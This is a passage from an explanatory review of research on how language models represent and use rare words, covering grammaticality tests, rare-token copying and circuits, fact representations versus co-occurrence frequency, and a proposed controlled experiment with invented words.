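Knowing what a word means is only part of having learned it. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether models can still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the words are rare. They started from BLiMP, a test with 67 types of grammatical contrast, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs of each type at three levels of word frequency. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral models with up to 72 billion parameters, so these results are more relevant to current systems than those for BERT.

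The rarest words made sentences much less probable, but had little effect on which sentence in a pair the models rated more probable. Accuracy was 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most common. The largest drop was in Gemma-4-31B, from 78.6% to 76.0%.

The losses were much larger where a contrast depends on information about a particular word. For example, *the enterprisers were lugged* is grammatical and *the enterprisers were lolled* is not, because *lug* takes an object and *loll* does not. Accuracy on one such test of the passive fell by an average of 14 points. It fell by 10 on a test of whether *himself* or *herself* refers to the right person, which depends on the gender of nouns such as *songster*. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement, which depends on visible endings, mostly held up. In one type of agreement test, it rose by 9 points with rare words,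 possibly because common words create more misleading associations.

A model can therefore encode that a rare word is a plural noun without encoding much else about it. A vector that represented only this would be stable across sentences and adequate for grammatical agreement, but useless for questions about meaning. White and Arase leave the analysis of the models' vectors to future work, so nobody has checked whether the words that cause errors also have the most stable vectors.

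Some of the decline may come from the sentences. Three native English speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs. On the types of contrast where models did worse with rare words, the share of pairs that people could not decide rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with the rarest. When people did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. By this measure, the models' decline on these contrasts was 6.7 points. It shrank to 4.2 when White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two people agreed with the intended answer, so the models have a real weakness with rare words, though people share part of it.

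The words are also less rare in these models' training data than they look. Words in the rarest group occur roughly 16 to 160 times per billion words of ordinary text. In ten trillion words, a word at the bottom of that range would appear about 160,000 times. Schick's rarest words occur fewer than ten times in almost a billion words, so the small losses in *FreqBLiMP* are weak evidence about words that a model has seen only a few dozen times.

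### Copying rare tokens

A model can also use a token without knowing what it means. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses a copying task in which the input is a random sequence of tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the random sequence again. The model has to supply the next token, which is *D* after *A B C D … A B C*. The rule is the same whatever the tokens are, so a model that applied it perfectly would do equally well on rare and common ones.

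On common whole words, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters were right 98.6% to 99.9% of the time. Accuracy was lower on tokens taken from across the whole vocabulary list, and it declined further down the list. Niu and colleagues use position in the list as a stand-in for rarity, because the tokeniser adds common sequences first. In the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and position was −0.76. The gap between rare and common tokens was largest early in training and had narrowed, but not closed, by step 4,000 of 143,000.

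Copying requires a model to recognise a token when it appears again, and a stable vector should make this easier. If rare tokens are more stable, stability alone evidently doesn't ensure that a model can use them well. But position in the vocabulary list is a rough measure of rarity. Tokens from the list include word fragments and capitalised forms, while the common words used for comparison are all whole words.

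In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences. They counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training text, kept only lowercase whole words, and matched the frequency groups for word length. With these controls, all the models with more than 70 million parameters copied at least 92.9% of tokens correctly in every group. Frequency had a statistically significant effect only in the 70-million-parameter model, where accuracy was 30.1% for the rarest group and 67.0% for the most common.

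Much of the gap in the earlier experiment may therefore come from the kinds of token involved. But the matched groups cover only about a 150-fold range of frequencies. Bayat Makou and colleagues left the rarest group out of the main comparison because only 97 of its tokens met their conditions.

They also examined how the models do the copying. For each frequency group, they removed as many of a model's internal connections as they could without changing its output much. The remaining connections are called a circuit. In the four bigger models, circuits were somewhat larger for rarer tokens than for common ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the circuit contained 3.2% of the connections for the rarest group and 2.5% for the most common.

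Two tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that this is not extra processing for rare tokens. In the first, they took the connections that appeared in only one group's circuit and added them to the connections shared by all groups. Accuracy on the other groups rose 81% as much as on that group in the smallest model, and 97% as much in the largest. In the second, they replaced the vector at the point of prediction with one from an input made of tokens from a different frequency group. In all but the smallest model, the output matched the answer for that input at least 94% of the time.

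The models therefore seem to copy rare and common tokens in the same way. This doesn't support the idea that models process rare tokens by a separate, less general mechanism, at least when the task requires only the token's identity. Bayat Makou and colleagues used CKA to compare each circuit with the full model, not to compare a word's vectors across contexts.

### Facts and how often words occur together

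The causality score, another geometric measure, is more closely connected to knowledge than self-similarity is. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they looked for one linear transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that turns the vector for *Miles Davis* into the vector from which the model predicts *trumpet*, and does the same for other musicians. They then used the transformation to edit a musician's vector and checked whether the model named the intended new instrument. The causality score is the share of edits that succeeded.

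Causality averaged above 90% once the two terms in a fact had appeared together often enough in training. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

Causality correlated more strongly with how often the two terms appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the first term alone (0.66). So how often a model has seen *Miles Davis* matters less than how often it has seen the name together with *trumpet*. A word can be common overall but rarely appear with the other term in a particular fact, and a single self-similarity score for each word cannot capture this.

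Inferring what a model knows from the geometry of its representations can be misleading. Given five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score was only 44%, so relying on it alone would have underestimated the model's knowledge. At one stage of training, the score would have led to an overestimate for the countries that foods come from, because causality had reached 65% while accuracy was only 42%.

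Merullo and colleagues measured causality and accuracy for the same facts and found that the two were usually close by the end of training, within 11 points on average. They did not measure self-similarity, and no comparable study has tested it against accuracy on the same words.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Such a test would have to vary how often a model sees a word separately from how diverse the word's contexts are, because the two rise together in ordinary text. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Attentive Mimicking*, provide part of the method. They removed most occurrences of common words from the training text, leaving between 1 and 128 of each, and compared the resulting vectors with those from the full text. Because the words were the same in both cases, differences in meaning could not explain the results.

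A word's vector improves with exposure in skip-gram, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The average cosine with the full-text vector was 0.09 after one occurrence, 0.42 after eight and 0.71 after 128. But Schick and Schütze did not vary the range of contexts separately from the number of occurrences, and a word with a single fixed vector has no self-similarity to measure.

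In a transformer, researchers could extend the idea of giving *dog* a second vocabulary entry by using several invented words, each with its own number of occurrences and range of contexts. For example:

| Invented word | Occurrences in training | Where it replaces *dog* |
|---|---|---|
| *dax* | 10,000 | All kinds of text |
| *wug* | 10,000 | Veterinary advice only |
| *blick* | 100 | All kinds of text |
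| *toma* | 100 | Veterinary advice only |

Each invented word would be a single token, so splitting could not affect the results. All four would mean the same as *dog*, which would remain common enough to use for comparison. The researchers would repeat this with several hundred other words, since the results for one word could be due to chance.

After training, researchers would put all four words into the same new sentences and measure self-similarity and drift in the middle layers, correcting for anisotropy. To measure accuracy, they could compare the model's predictions after *dax* with its predictions after *dog* in the same sentence, and ask it to complete sentences such as *A dax is a kind of ___*. They would need to test the words in sentences from the training text as well as new ones, because they could detect overfitting only by comparing the two.

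If *wug* were more stable than *dax*, and the model handled *wug* well in the veterinary sentences it had seen but badly in new sentences about police dogs, that would be overfitting of the kind Wolfe and Caliskan describe. If *blick* were more stable than *dax* but the model handled both equally well in new sentences, stability would not be a sign of poor learning.

Even a strong overall correlation between stability and errors would not show that self-similarity reflects how well a model has learned a word, because seeing a word only 100 times could cause both. A stricter test compares invented words that occur equally often and in the same range of contexts, but stand for different ordinary words. If the model handles the more stable ones worse in new sentences, self-similarity provides information about learning that frequency counts do not.

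The experiment should also include words with a narrow meaning, such as *colitis*. An invented word that replaced *colitis* 10,000 times would probably be more stable than *dax*. If the model handled both invented words equally well, a high self-similarity score would not by itself show that a model had learned a word badly. Researchers would have to compare each word with others that have a similar range of meaning.

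The model would not need to be large by current standards, but it should be at least as big as BERT-base, because smaller BERT models don't show the usual relation between frequency and variation. The researchers should also train several copies with different random seeds, since Kobayashi and colleagues' results for BERT-base varied enough between copies that a single training run could be misleading.
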